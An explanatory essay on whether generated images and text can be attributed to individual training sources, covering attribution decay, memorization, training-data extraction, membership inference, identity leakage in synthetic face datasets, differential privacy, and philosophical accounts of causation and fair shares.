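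Another concern is that averaging over an ensemble may itself weaken the effect of each source. *Bagging*, which means averaging over models trained on random parts of the data, does so for any learning method with bounded outputs, according to a proof in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023). Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, extend this result to other kinds of averaging. Take a prediction between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of a pixel, and average it over models trained on every possible half of $n$ data points. The typical change from removing one point (the root mean square over all points) is then at most

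$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n-1}}$$

This is about 0.03 for 256 points and 0.006 for 8,192, so an ideal ensemble of this kind would show attribution decay even if its members did not.

Dai and Gifford averaged over about 22 members, though, not every possible half. If the codes are evenly spread, Barber and Samworth's general formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for 22 members, however many sources there are. So averaging may make the radius smaller than in a single model, but it does not guarantee that the radius shrinks as the data grows.

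*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes two ordinary models trained on sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs with no photograph in common. Given the same noise, they generated nearly identical faces in most of the examples. The same celebrities may have been in both sets, so this is better evidence about the effect of single photographs than of single people. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), the outputs of pairs of models trained on separate images differed about ten times less when each model had at least 10,000 training images than when each had 1,000 or fewer, at least in the late stages of generation, when little noise remains.

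In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on two separate sets of 30,000 photographs from a collection of faces, and again got similar outputs from the same noise. They explain much of the similarity by two statistics, the average picture and the way pixels vary together, which are almost the same in any large random sample. When they split the data so that these statistics differed, the outputs became much less alike. One ordinary photograph hardly changes these statistics. Fine details take more data to learn, so individual photographs might matter more for those details.

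The agreement between models also depends on how the pictures are generated. Many generators add fresh noise at every step, and Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) found in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* that this added noise largely determines the final image. Across different models and starting noise, the average similarity between images was 0.91 with the same added noise and 0.02 with different added noise, where 1 is a perfect match. Two models trained on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures still gave similar images when they shared the added noise. Dai and Gifford also kept this noise fixed, which may partly explain why the radius is small. But they did so for training sets of every size, so the fixed noise can't explain why the radius shrinks.

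An unusual person's influence may differ from the average. The radius is the largest effect of any source, so it would reflect one especially influential celebrity in the collection. But that collection has about 20 photographs per person, whereas a web dataset may contain thousands of pictures of one actor and a single picture of Marta. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) models the contribution of a data point $z$ to a model's performance as roughly $c(z)/k^{\alpha(z)}$, where $k$ is the size of the dataset. Both $c$ and $\alpha$ vary between data points, so one person's influence may start higher than another's or fade more slowly as the dataset grows. The formula describes performance in models that learn to predict labels, so applying it to generated pictures is only an analogy.

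Finally, each test removes only one source, so all pictures of Recife together could have a large effect even when the radius is small. Whether anyone can have a moral claim in such a case is a separate question. Dai and Gifford say that their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups. They also suggest that a developer could keep generating until a picture has a low enough radius, which might help answer an accusation of copying.

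### Does the same happen with text?

Dai and Gifford expect attribution decay in other types of model too, because they think the redundancy is in the data. According to MIT's own account of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), whether the decay occurs in large language models is still an open question.

In an earlier study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found that influence on text is spread widely but unevenly across training passages. They estimated how much each of millions of passages influenced particular answers, using models with up to 52 billion weights. On their scale, a passage scores 1 if adding another copy of it would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as probable. For the eight answers whose scores they plotted, no passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. They concluded that the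 model had learned these answers from many passages together.

The most influential 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. But in a search of five million passages, 1 percent is 50,000, which could come from thousands of authors. The percentages are also rough, since they leave out the passages that made an answer less likely.

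Individual passages sometimes mattered much more in a small model. In one test, a chatbot had jokingly described Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister and mentioned the band Nickelback. For a model with 810 million weights, a passage about Nickelback had an influence of 2.57, enough to make the answer about 13 times as probable. The passage that Grosse and colleagues show for the largest model, a political satire, scored only 0.096. This suggests that larger models depend less on any one passage that happens to share a few words with the answer. But it doesn't establish attribution decay, because showing that would require varying the amount of training data. The scores are also influence-function estimates, with all the problems described above, not results of retraining.

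One person's influence also depends on the type of answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) ranked five million documents by their estimated influence on answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. They almost never contained the answers to simple mathematical problems, for which the models relied less on individual documents and more on general demonstrations of how to solve such problems. Someone whose page is one of the few sources for a fact may therefore have much more influence on an answer than someone who posted one of thousands of worked equations.

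More recent experiments do vary the amount of data, but they measure memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and other texts, each between one and 256 times, into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models with 8 billion weights memorized almost every kind of text less well when trained on the larger set. This dilution resembles attribution decay. However, with the same data and number of copies, these models memorized more than models with 1 billion weights, and commercial developers have increased both data and model size. The experiment tested whether a model could recall the inserted text, such as a detail from someone's biography, but not whether that biography changed answers about anything else.

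Evidence from removing text and retraining is still limited. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) tests removal on models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. It attributes the small effect of small removals to each text contributing less as the dataset grows, but this explanation doesn't come from comparing datasets of different sizes. For writing style, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that influence is usually spread over several training passages. Its retraining tests covered only four generated texts and removed at least 20 passages at a time, so they don't show what one passage or writer contributed.

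Directly measuring the effect of a single text takes many training runs, even with a small model. For *LoRIF* (2026), researchers further trained GPT2-small, an early language model, with and without each of 50 texts. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out training noise, which took 2,550 runs for a dataset of one size. A direct test of attribution decay would have to repeat the experiment at several dataset sizes, with and without all of one person's writing.

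## Can an output give away someone it does not show?

A model may disclose something about a person even if removing her data would barely change most outputs. The right prompt may reproduce her photograph, and a generated face that supposedly belongs to nobody may match hers in a face recognition system. Just revealing that she was in the data can harm her, for instance if the data came from patients with a particular disease.

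### Two senses of memorization

By one definition, a model has memorized a training example if someone who doesn't have the example can get the model to reproduce it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, count a generated picture as extracted if its pixels are within a set distance of a training image. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result plainly showed him but failed this strict test because it wasn't a near-copy of any particular training photograph.

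The other sense is closer to the leave-one-out test. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, ask how much better a model does on an example because it trained on it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

$A(S)$ is the model that results from training on a random subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ is its performance on the example $x$. The first term averages over subsets that contain $x$, and the second over subsets that don't. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 of the models were trained on any given document and 300 were not. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly.

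A news report about a Texas student whose school had suspended him for his views on homosexuality scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on the report predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. Formulaic notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because the models had learned the same wording from other notices.

The two senses can therefore disagree. A text with many copies is easy to extract, but removing one copy makes almost no difference.

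An example that a model has memorized, in either sense, may not affect its other outputs. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, defines memorization as an example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example, and notes that some memorized examples have no significant effect on any other prediction. A model could memorize Marta's photograph and still draw every other fruit seller as it would have without training on that photograph.

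### Why models memorize rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that accurate models have to memorize some examples. Suppose a model is trained on $n$ photographs to name the birds in them, and one species appears in only one photograph. If the other photographs don't reveal the species' name, the model can label that photograph correctly only by memorizing its label. This doesn't help with new photographs if the species is so rare that it will never come up again, but it does help if the species makes up about one in $n$ of all birds, because it will then come up again. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a model has to memorize both kinds of example to be as accurate as possible.

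Large collections of images and text contain many such rare types, which together make up the *long tail* of the data. Feldman proves that, on average,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{one-off examples that the model gets wrong})$$

where $\tau_1$ depends on how common the rare types are. In one of his examples, there are 50,000 training examples from a typical long-tailed distribution, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17 percent of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, a model that merely guesses on these gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds $0.9 \times 0.17 \times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest possible error of about 15 percent.

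The proof covers the labels a classifier assigns, not generated pictures. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments with images and text support the theory, though it is unclear how well its assumptions fit more typical datasets. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the theory may extend to generative models. If it does, a model is most likely to retain the data of people who look or write least like everyone else.

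### Getting training images back

Nasr and colleagues searched for memorized images in Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical ones. They identified 94 copies of training images with a formula, and inspecting the results by eye brought the total to 109. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 percent of them.

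That is about 0.03 percent of the captions, although these were the images most likely to be memorized. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. With Imagen, a larger Google model, the method extracted 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues also tried images unlike anything else in the data, as Feldman's theory would suggest. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual images. At least some models can therefore reproduce images that were not duplicated in their training data.

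In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) retested Stable Diffusion on 61 images that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, using 1,826 prompts known to trigger them. Only 39 of the resulting pictures, or 2.1 percent, were pixel-level copies, and they copied five of the 61 images. More often, the model repeated only the layout.

Resemblance alone doesn't show memorization, because a picture generated from an image's caption will resemble that image more than it resembles random ones, even if the model has not memorized it. When Majhi and Bagchi used random images as the comparison, their test wrongly classified 596 of 2,365 control images as memorized. They then used a stricter comparison, based on how closely pictures generated from the controls' captions resembled the controls. This confirmed 36 of the 61 images as memorized, with an expected share of false discoveries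 of at most 5 percent. That test used a typical picture for each prompt. Using the closest picture instead confirmed about 46, so the model copies some images only occasionally.

Stable Diffusion 2 mainly copies *templates*, which are layouts that many training images share. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each of the model's pictures with its own presumed source, they could not confirm a single copy. But 1,184 of 1,576 pictures copied some image on their list of candidates. So even an obvious copy may not be traceable to one photograph or person.

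Copying becomes rarer as the training set grows. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and generated 500 pictures with each. With 100 training images, 483 of the pictures were copies. The number fell to 103 with 500 training images, to two with 1,000 and to zero with the full 50,000. But 500 pictures are too few to establish that copying has stopped. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures with 16 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and extracted 1,280 different training images. At that rate, about one for every 820 pictures, a sample of 500 could easily contain no copies.

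Language models can reproduce passages much longer than the few words that might identify someone. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim blocks from the first *Harry Potter* book as long as 821 words for GPT-4.1 and 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extraction rates also depend on the method. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the largest Llama 2 model reproduced 7.2 percent of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* when it always chose the likeliest next token. Counting passages by the model's probability of producing them gave a rate of 20.9 percent. Both books are famous and widely quoted, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat someone's blog post.

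### Detecting who was in the training data

*Membership inference* tests whether a given example was in the training data, and it works even if the model never reproduces the example. The simplest version measures the model's loss on a photograph. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that the photograph was one of them. However, a photograph that is easy to reconstruct can have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. A better test uses comparison models, some trained with the photograph and some without it, and checks which group's losses are closer to the target model's.

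With this test, Nasr and colleagues detected about 71 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that a generator had trained on, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The million generated pictures had reproduced only 2.5 percent of the collection, so most training images were detectable even though no output had reproduced them. The easiest images to detect looked very different from the rest of the collection, which fits Feldman's argument. The hardest all had duplicates.

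This test requires access to the model's weights and enough computing power to train similar models, which rules it out for most outsiders and for the largest generators. It also assumes that the photograph is real. *MGI* (2026) reports that existing membership tests systematically mistake a model's own outputs for its training images.

### Do generated faces belong to real people?

*Identity leakage* occurs when a generator produces faces with the identities of people in its training data. The pose, lighting and expression can all be new, so a search for copied photographs would miss it.

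In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021), Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn studied StyleGAN2, which was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 real faces. StyleGAN2 is a *generative adversarial network*, an older type of generator that is trained alongside a second network. The second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. Tinsley and colleagues used five face recognition systems to check whether the training faces were closer to generated faces than to each other.

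Two of the five systems showed leakage, two showed the opposite, and the most accurate showed no significant difference. At a threshold where one of the systems that showed leakage wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of real strangers, it matched real people to generated faces 6.6 times as often.

This doesn't prove leakage, because Tinsley and colleagues did not compare the generated faces with people outside the training data. They also used a setting that keeps generated faces fairly close to the average, and such faces may be closer to everyone's. Majhi and Bagchi show with artificial data that this can happen. Their generator had no access to the training points, but its samples clustered where the data was densest, and an established test for copying wrongly indicated copying.

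Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, did include people from outside the training data in their test. They built a classifier that recognised 8,631 people and trained generators on different photographs of some of those people. They then generated about 17,000 faces with each generator and flagged anyone the classifier recognised in more than 20 of them. When StyleGAN had trained on 111 people, about 70 percent of those flagged had been in the training data, compared with 1.3 percent for random guesses. With 880 people, this fell to 14 percent, barely better than the 10 percent for guessing.

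However, having many people in the data did not protect those with the most photographs. In another experiment, the training data contained 80 people with 300 photographs each and 2,000 people with 20 each. The 80 made up 56 percent of the people flagged, while the test could not distinguish the 2,000 from people who were not in the data. So generated faces may expose an actor with thousands of pictures online even if they do not expose Marta. But Feldman's argument suggests that even a single photograph is at risk if it is unusual enough.

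Companies and researchers also generate datasets of faces so they can train face recognition systems without photographs of real people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared six such datasets with the photographs used to train their generators and inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each. In all six, they found generated faces that several observers agreed showed a real person from the training data. One of these datasets was DCFace, whose creators had already removed faces too similar to real ones.

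The researchers did not rely on similarity scores alone, because almost every generated face scored high enough to match somebody. Some of the highest-scoring pairs showed small children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart, and some of the generated images contained no face.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* that the scores can be misleading. They tested nine synthetic datasets with five recognition systems, using a threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. Almost every generated face matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photographs, even for datasets whose generators had never used it. If that error rate held, comparing a new face with the whole collection would produce nearly 500 false matches. The results also varied widely between systems. One matched 0.3 percent of the faces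 in a dataset called HyperFace to a collection of celebrity photographs, and another matched 97.4 percent.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a different measure, *Scaled Overlap*. For each generated face, they find the most similar real face. For each real face, they find the most similar face of a different real person. They average the similarity scores over the five systems, and compare the two sets of scores:

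$$\text{SO} = 100 \int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\, F_R(x)\, dx$$

Here $f_S$ is the distribution of the generated faces' scores, and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real faces whose score is below $x$. The result is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen generated face is closer to its nearest real person than a randomly chosen real face is to its nearest stranger. A value of 50 means no excess similarity, and higher values indicate leakage. The measure can also compare whole identities by first averaging all the pictures of each real or synthetic person.

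Of the nine datasets, IDNet, SFace2 and CemiFace leak by this identity-level measure. The table compares them with two datasets that stay below 50.

| Synthetic dataset | Score against real faces used to make it | Score against real faces not used |
|---|---|---|
| IDNet | 57.1 (CASIA-WebFace) | 44.9 (WebFace4M) |
| SFace2 | 68.5 (CASIA-WebFace) | 42.4 (WebFace4M) |
| CemiFace | 93.3 (WebFace4M) | 13.3 (FFHQ) |
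| IDiff-Face | 38.8 (FFHQ) | 47.6 (WebFace4M) |
| SynFace | 33.3 (FFHQ) | 39.1 (WebFace4M) |

CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but its leak came from WebFace4M, whose faces it used to determine which identities to generate. For each supposedly synthetic person, five of the 55 pictures were copies of real photographs. Without those copies, the identity-level score was still about 89.

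Scaled Overlap adapts the test for copying that raised a false alarm in Majhi and Bagchi's experiment, so a dataset could in principle score above 50 without leakage. However, no dataset scored above 50 against real faces that its makers had not used, which makes the three positive results more convincing.

A dataset can score below 50 and still contain individual matches. DCFace scored at most 45.3, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had found such matches in it. Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset, so a few close matches among half a million pictures hardly affect the score.

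Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten real photographs closest to each generated face. These most often showed six to eight different people, and in most datasets a single person dominated the list for fewer than 5 percent of faces. The researchers conclude that most synthetic faces draw on several identities. Resemblance doesn't establish whose photographs influenced a face, but the result fits the evidence that individual influence is usually small.

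### A guarantee for each person

Failing to find a leak doesn't rule one out, since someone may later devise a better test. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that applies to every possible test. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for all such pairs and every set $R$ of possible results,

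$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in R]$$

Take $\varepsilon = 1$, so that $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72, and let $R$ be the set of models for which some membership test indicates that Marta was in the data. If the test wrongly indicates this for 1 percent of models trained without her, it can correctly indicate it for at most 2.72 percent of models trained with her. Without this protection, the test on CIFAR-10 detected 71 percent of images at the same false-alarm rate.

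The guarantee covers any number of pictures generated with the model. But it has to apply to all of a person's photographs together, not just to each one separately. If it covers single photographs with $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor for someone with 20 photographs is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too large to offer any protection.

Protection of this strength also reduces accuracy. Feldman explains that a procedure with $\varepsilon$ around 1 cannot memorize individual labels, and he cites a classifier of house numbers that reached 82.7 percent accuracy with differential privacy and 92.8 percent without. The loss can be greater for rare groups, because a model has to memorize more of what it learns about them. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that existing privacy techniques did not offer an acceptable trade-off for diffusion models.

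Attribution decay does not have this drawback, but it can fail to protect individual people in a large dataset. Removing any one of them hardly changes a typical picture, but Dai and Gifford found this trend only in an average over generated pictures. Suppose a generator reproduces Marta's photograph once in a million pictures and her data makes no difference to the rest. On a scale where the greatest possible change is 1, her photograph adds at most 0.000001 to the average. Yet a service that generates a million pictures a day would reproduce it about once a day.

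Measurements that each reveal very little about Marta may together reveal that she was in the data. When Nasr and colleagues averaged the loss over several samples of noise and over mirrored versions of each image, they detected 44 percent of training images instead of 7 percent, while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images. Differential privacy limits how much the measurements can reveal in total about any person, whereas attribution decay describes what usually happens to one picture.

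Even differential privacy is not meant to prevent every harm from data. Dwork (2011), one of its inventors, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise whether or not she took part in the study, so the finding harms her, not the use of her data. Mary also benefits, because the finding leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

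A generative model can affect someone in the same way. Suppose a model trained on health records learns that market traders often have back trouble, and an insurer who knows Marta's job asks it about her risks. The answer may be right about Marta even if the model never trained on her records, and if it did, deleting them would not change the answer. Every other market trader could make the same complaint, including those whose records nobody collected.

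## If no single person makes a difference, can anyone have a claim?

A picture that discloses nothing about Marta may still come partly from her photograph, and she might want a say in its use or a share of what it earns. The obvious objection is that the picture would have looked the same without her photograph. In MIT's account of the work on attribution decay, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves an output unchanged, the data did not affect the output, so it makes little sense to attribute the output to it. Dai adds that if this is true of each piece of data individually, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

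As an argument against Marta's claim, this needs three premises:

1. The output would have been the same without Marta's photograph.
2. Data that makes no difference to an output is not responsible for it.
3. People have no claim on an output if their data is not responsible for it.

It follows that Marta has no claim on the picture. If we repeat the argument for each person in the training data, nobody has a claim. Yavuz (2026) reports in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* that Dai thinks a company facing an infringement claim could use this reasoning by removing the copyrighted image and showing that the output stays the same.

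The premise that the output would have been the same can be tested by measurement. It is false for near-copies of training images and, strictly speaking, for almost every other picture, since some pixel will usually change. But if "the same" means "too similar for anyone to care", the premise is probably true in Marta's case and for most pictures from a large model. The other two premises are harder to defend.

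### When several causes are each enough

Ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him, so no single soldier made a difference to whether he died. If people are responsible only when they make a difference, none of the soldiers is responsible, which is absurd. Philosophers use the term *overdetermination* for cases where each of several causes is unnecessary because the others would have produced the same result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result, but the candidate still won because of those votes.

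Lawyers call the rejected principle the *but-for test*, under which something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) notes that many legal texts still officially endorse this test, and calls it "painfully inadequate" as a general definition.

In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative, the *NESS test*, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the result. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) explains that the events in the set must all have actually happened, and that the set must not be sufficient without the event in question. Any six votes are enough to win the election and five are not, so each of the eleven voters is a cause. In the firing squad, a single bullet is sufficient by itself, so each soldier is a cause too.

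If attribution decay comes from redundancy in the data, as Dai and Gifford suspect, it is overdetermination on a huge scale, and removing one source at a time is a poor way to find causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) similarly argues that experiments that switch off parts of a neural network systematically miss redundant causes, and that only testing every combination of parts is guaranteed to find them all.

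Removing sources in groups would therefore be more informative. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing failures in systems of several AI agents, proves a connection between group removal and the NESS test for cases where adding a factor never prevents the result. In those cases, a factor is a NESS cause if and only if it belongs to a set whose removal would have prevented the result, when removing only some of the set would not have. Training data doesn't always meet the condition that added factors never prevent the result, since a training example can make an output less likely.

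Holding only difference-makers responsible would also have the odd result that a developer could get rid of Marta's claim by scraping her neighbours' photographs too, since each would then make the others redundant. Dai acknowledged the irony to Yavuz: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Conversely, Marta could gain a claim because the developer had deleted somebody else's picture. Dai and Gifford think that removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute, according to Kaptur, a publication on visual technology.

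So a photograph can be partly responsible for an output without making a difference to it. But the NESS test makes it too easy for a photograph to count as a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient", and for generated pictures the definition greatly affects which photographs count. If the result to explain is the exact pixels, nearly every training image is a cause, even of the bicycle pump. If the result is any recognisable fruit stall, the causes may still include every photograph of a stall in the data. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so Marta gets the same answer as an actor with 3,000 photographs.

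Halpern reviews a way to add degrees. A cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this cause alone. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six would have had a degree of 1. These degrees can't serve as shares of a payment, because they add up to 11/6 in one election and 6 in the other.

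### The harmless torturers

Moral philosophers have long discussed a similar argument about harm, which Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the inefficacy argument. It holds that if one act of a certain kind makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives you no reason not to do it. The best-known case against it is Derek Parfit's story of the harmless torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a version in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. A single switch raises the current too little for the victim to notice, but all thousand together cause him terrible pain. Each person who flips a switch can truthfully say that the victim would have felt the same if they hadn't.

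Kagan thinks such people are usually wrong to believe they make no difference. He compares them with shoppers who buy chickens from a butcher. The butcher orders 25 more each time he sells 25, so most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens raised. But a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, which comes to one chicken on average. Kagan argues that the torture machine must have a threshold too. The victim feels nothing with every switch off and agony with every switch on, so at some point one more switch must change how he feels.

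Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that this is too quick. Pain may get worse without any sharp boundary, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. A picture's resemblance to Recife probably works the same way. If we removed photographs of the city from the training data one by one, the pictures would look less and less like Recife, but it would be strange to insist that removing one particular photograph ended the resemblance.

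If Kagan is right, Marta's photograph had some chance of making a large difference to what the model can draw. That chance might justify paying her for its use, at a price agreed before training, when nobody knows which photographs will matter. But it doesn't give her a claim over a particular picture once a leave-one-out test has shown that the picture did not depend on her photograph.

Nefsky's own view is more favourable to Marta. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little to feel. Nefsky argues that an act can make real progress towards an outcome even if it doesn't change the outcome. In *Featured Philosop-her*,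 Nefsky (2016) points out that people often think of their votes in this way. Marta's photograph could likewise have helped to make the picture even though the picture would have looked the same without it.

But Nefsky explains why people should act while the outcome is still open, and she doesn't discuss what contributors are owed afterwards. Her view applies most directly to an illustrator deciding whether to withdraw her drawings from training. One withdrawal will have no noticeable effect, but a hundred thousand might. Nefsky also rejects the simpler view that adding water to the cart is enough to make someone a participant in relieving the thirst, and that participation alone gives a reason to act. The parallel view about data is that anyone whose photograph changed the weights took part in making every output. If Nefsky is right that participation matters only where a contribution can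 help, changing the weights slightly isn't enough.

Both examples also differ from training in who acts. The torturers flip their own switches and the donors pour in their own water, but Marta only appeared in a photograph. The developer used all the photographs, as though one person had flipped all thousand switches, so it can't say that its conduct made no difference. This is a reason to hold the developer responsible for what its model does, but not yet a reason to give Marta a claim on the pictures.

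Suppose instead that somebody takes a pint of water from Marta's kitchen without asking and pours it into the cart. She can demand a pint back, whether or not anyone in the desert feels the benefit. So someone can have a claim over the use of something even if that use had no noticeable effect. But her claim is for the water, not for a share of the relief. The premise that people have no claim on an output if their data isn't responsible for it may therefore be true, but they could still have other claims against the developer. Photographs are a harder case than water, because copying one doesn't take it away from its owner.

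### Three interchangeable photographs

Suppose that Marta, Ana and Rosa each appear in a different photograph of a mango stall. A model needs at least one of these photographs in its training data to generate a picture worth 9 to a customer, and any one is enough. If only Marta withdraws, the picture is still worth 9, so her leave-one-out value is $9 - 9 = 0$, and so are Ana's and Rosa's. If all three withdraw, the loss is 9, even though their individual values add up to 0.

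To value contributors to image generators, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) instead use in *SurrogateSHAP* the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that shares out a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over all orders in which contributors could join. For contributor $i$ among $n$ contributors, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

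Here $N$ is the set of all contributors, $S$ is any group that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group can produce without anyone else. Three women can join in six orders. Whoever comes first raises the value from 0 to 9, and the other two add nothing. Marta comes first in two of the six orders, so her Shapley value is

$$\frac{2 \times 9 + 4 \times 0}{6} = 3$$

Ana and Rosa also get 3 each, which uses up the 9.

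| Measure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | The loss if one woman withdraws and the others stay |
| Joint removal | 9 for all three | The loss if they withdraw together |
| Value alone | 9 each | What the model could produce with only her photograph |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 each | How many others must go before the picture depends on her |
| Shapley value | 3 each | What she adds, averaged over all orders of joining |

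All of these numbers are correct, and a developer might use several of them. If the three women compete to sell their photographs, the price should fall towards 0, because the developer needs only one. If they bargain together, they can ask for anything up to 9. But how much each woman could charge is a separate question from how much she is owed.

The Shapley value takes into account only what people contribute. If Ana sold her photograph, Rosa gave hers away and the developer took Marta's from a private family page, each still gets 3. Engineers nevertheless often treat the Shapley value as if it settled the matter. *AME* (2026) calls it the gold standard for this kind of division because of its "axiomatic fairness", and *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) writes of assigning data providers the reward that they "deserve". The axioms are attractive. They require, for example, that the shares add up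 to the total, that contributors who add the same to every group get the same share, and that anyone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. The picture needs a developer as well as a photograph, so the developer could be included as a fourth party. It would add 9 whenever it comes after at least one of the women, which happens in three quarters of the orders, so its share would be 6.75. Each woman's share would then be 0.75, although their photographs are as useful as before. The formula doesn't determine whether the developer should be included, so someone has to decide.

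Kagan raises a related problem with equal shares. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting each with five lives would imply that the fifth was right to join, even if she could instead have saved someone who died. The Shapley value also gives each rescuer five lives in this example. That may be a fair way to divide the thanks, but it is a bad measure of the difference the fifth person made.

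The shares are also hard to compute for real models. Three contributors form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and each further contributor doubles the number. In principle, every group needs its own trained model. Lu and colleagues avoid this by using the finished model and counting only the pictures it generates from prompts associated with the members of each group. They identify contributors by labels in the captions, such as an artist's name, which works for Van Gogh. Marta's photograph has no such label, so the calculation would leave her out.

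### What if everyone withdrew?

Dai accepts that the argument changes when people act together. He told Yavuz that if someone took every artwork out of the dataset, "obviously the model wouldn't exist". Yavuz replies that developers could still use public-domain works and plenty of other material.

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an image generator could imitate artists after training on almost no art. The researchers trained it on about nine million photographs, having filtered out paintings, drawings and most other art. In a sample of 10,000, about 0.7 percent still showed some artwork. They then gave the model between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. When people compared the results for style, 76.2 percent preferred its imitations to those Stable Diffusion produced when given the artist's name. Another imitation method, built on Stable Diffusion,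 which had been trained on art, beat the new model in 68.5 percent of comparisons.

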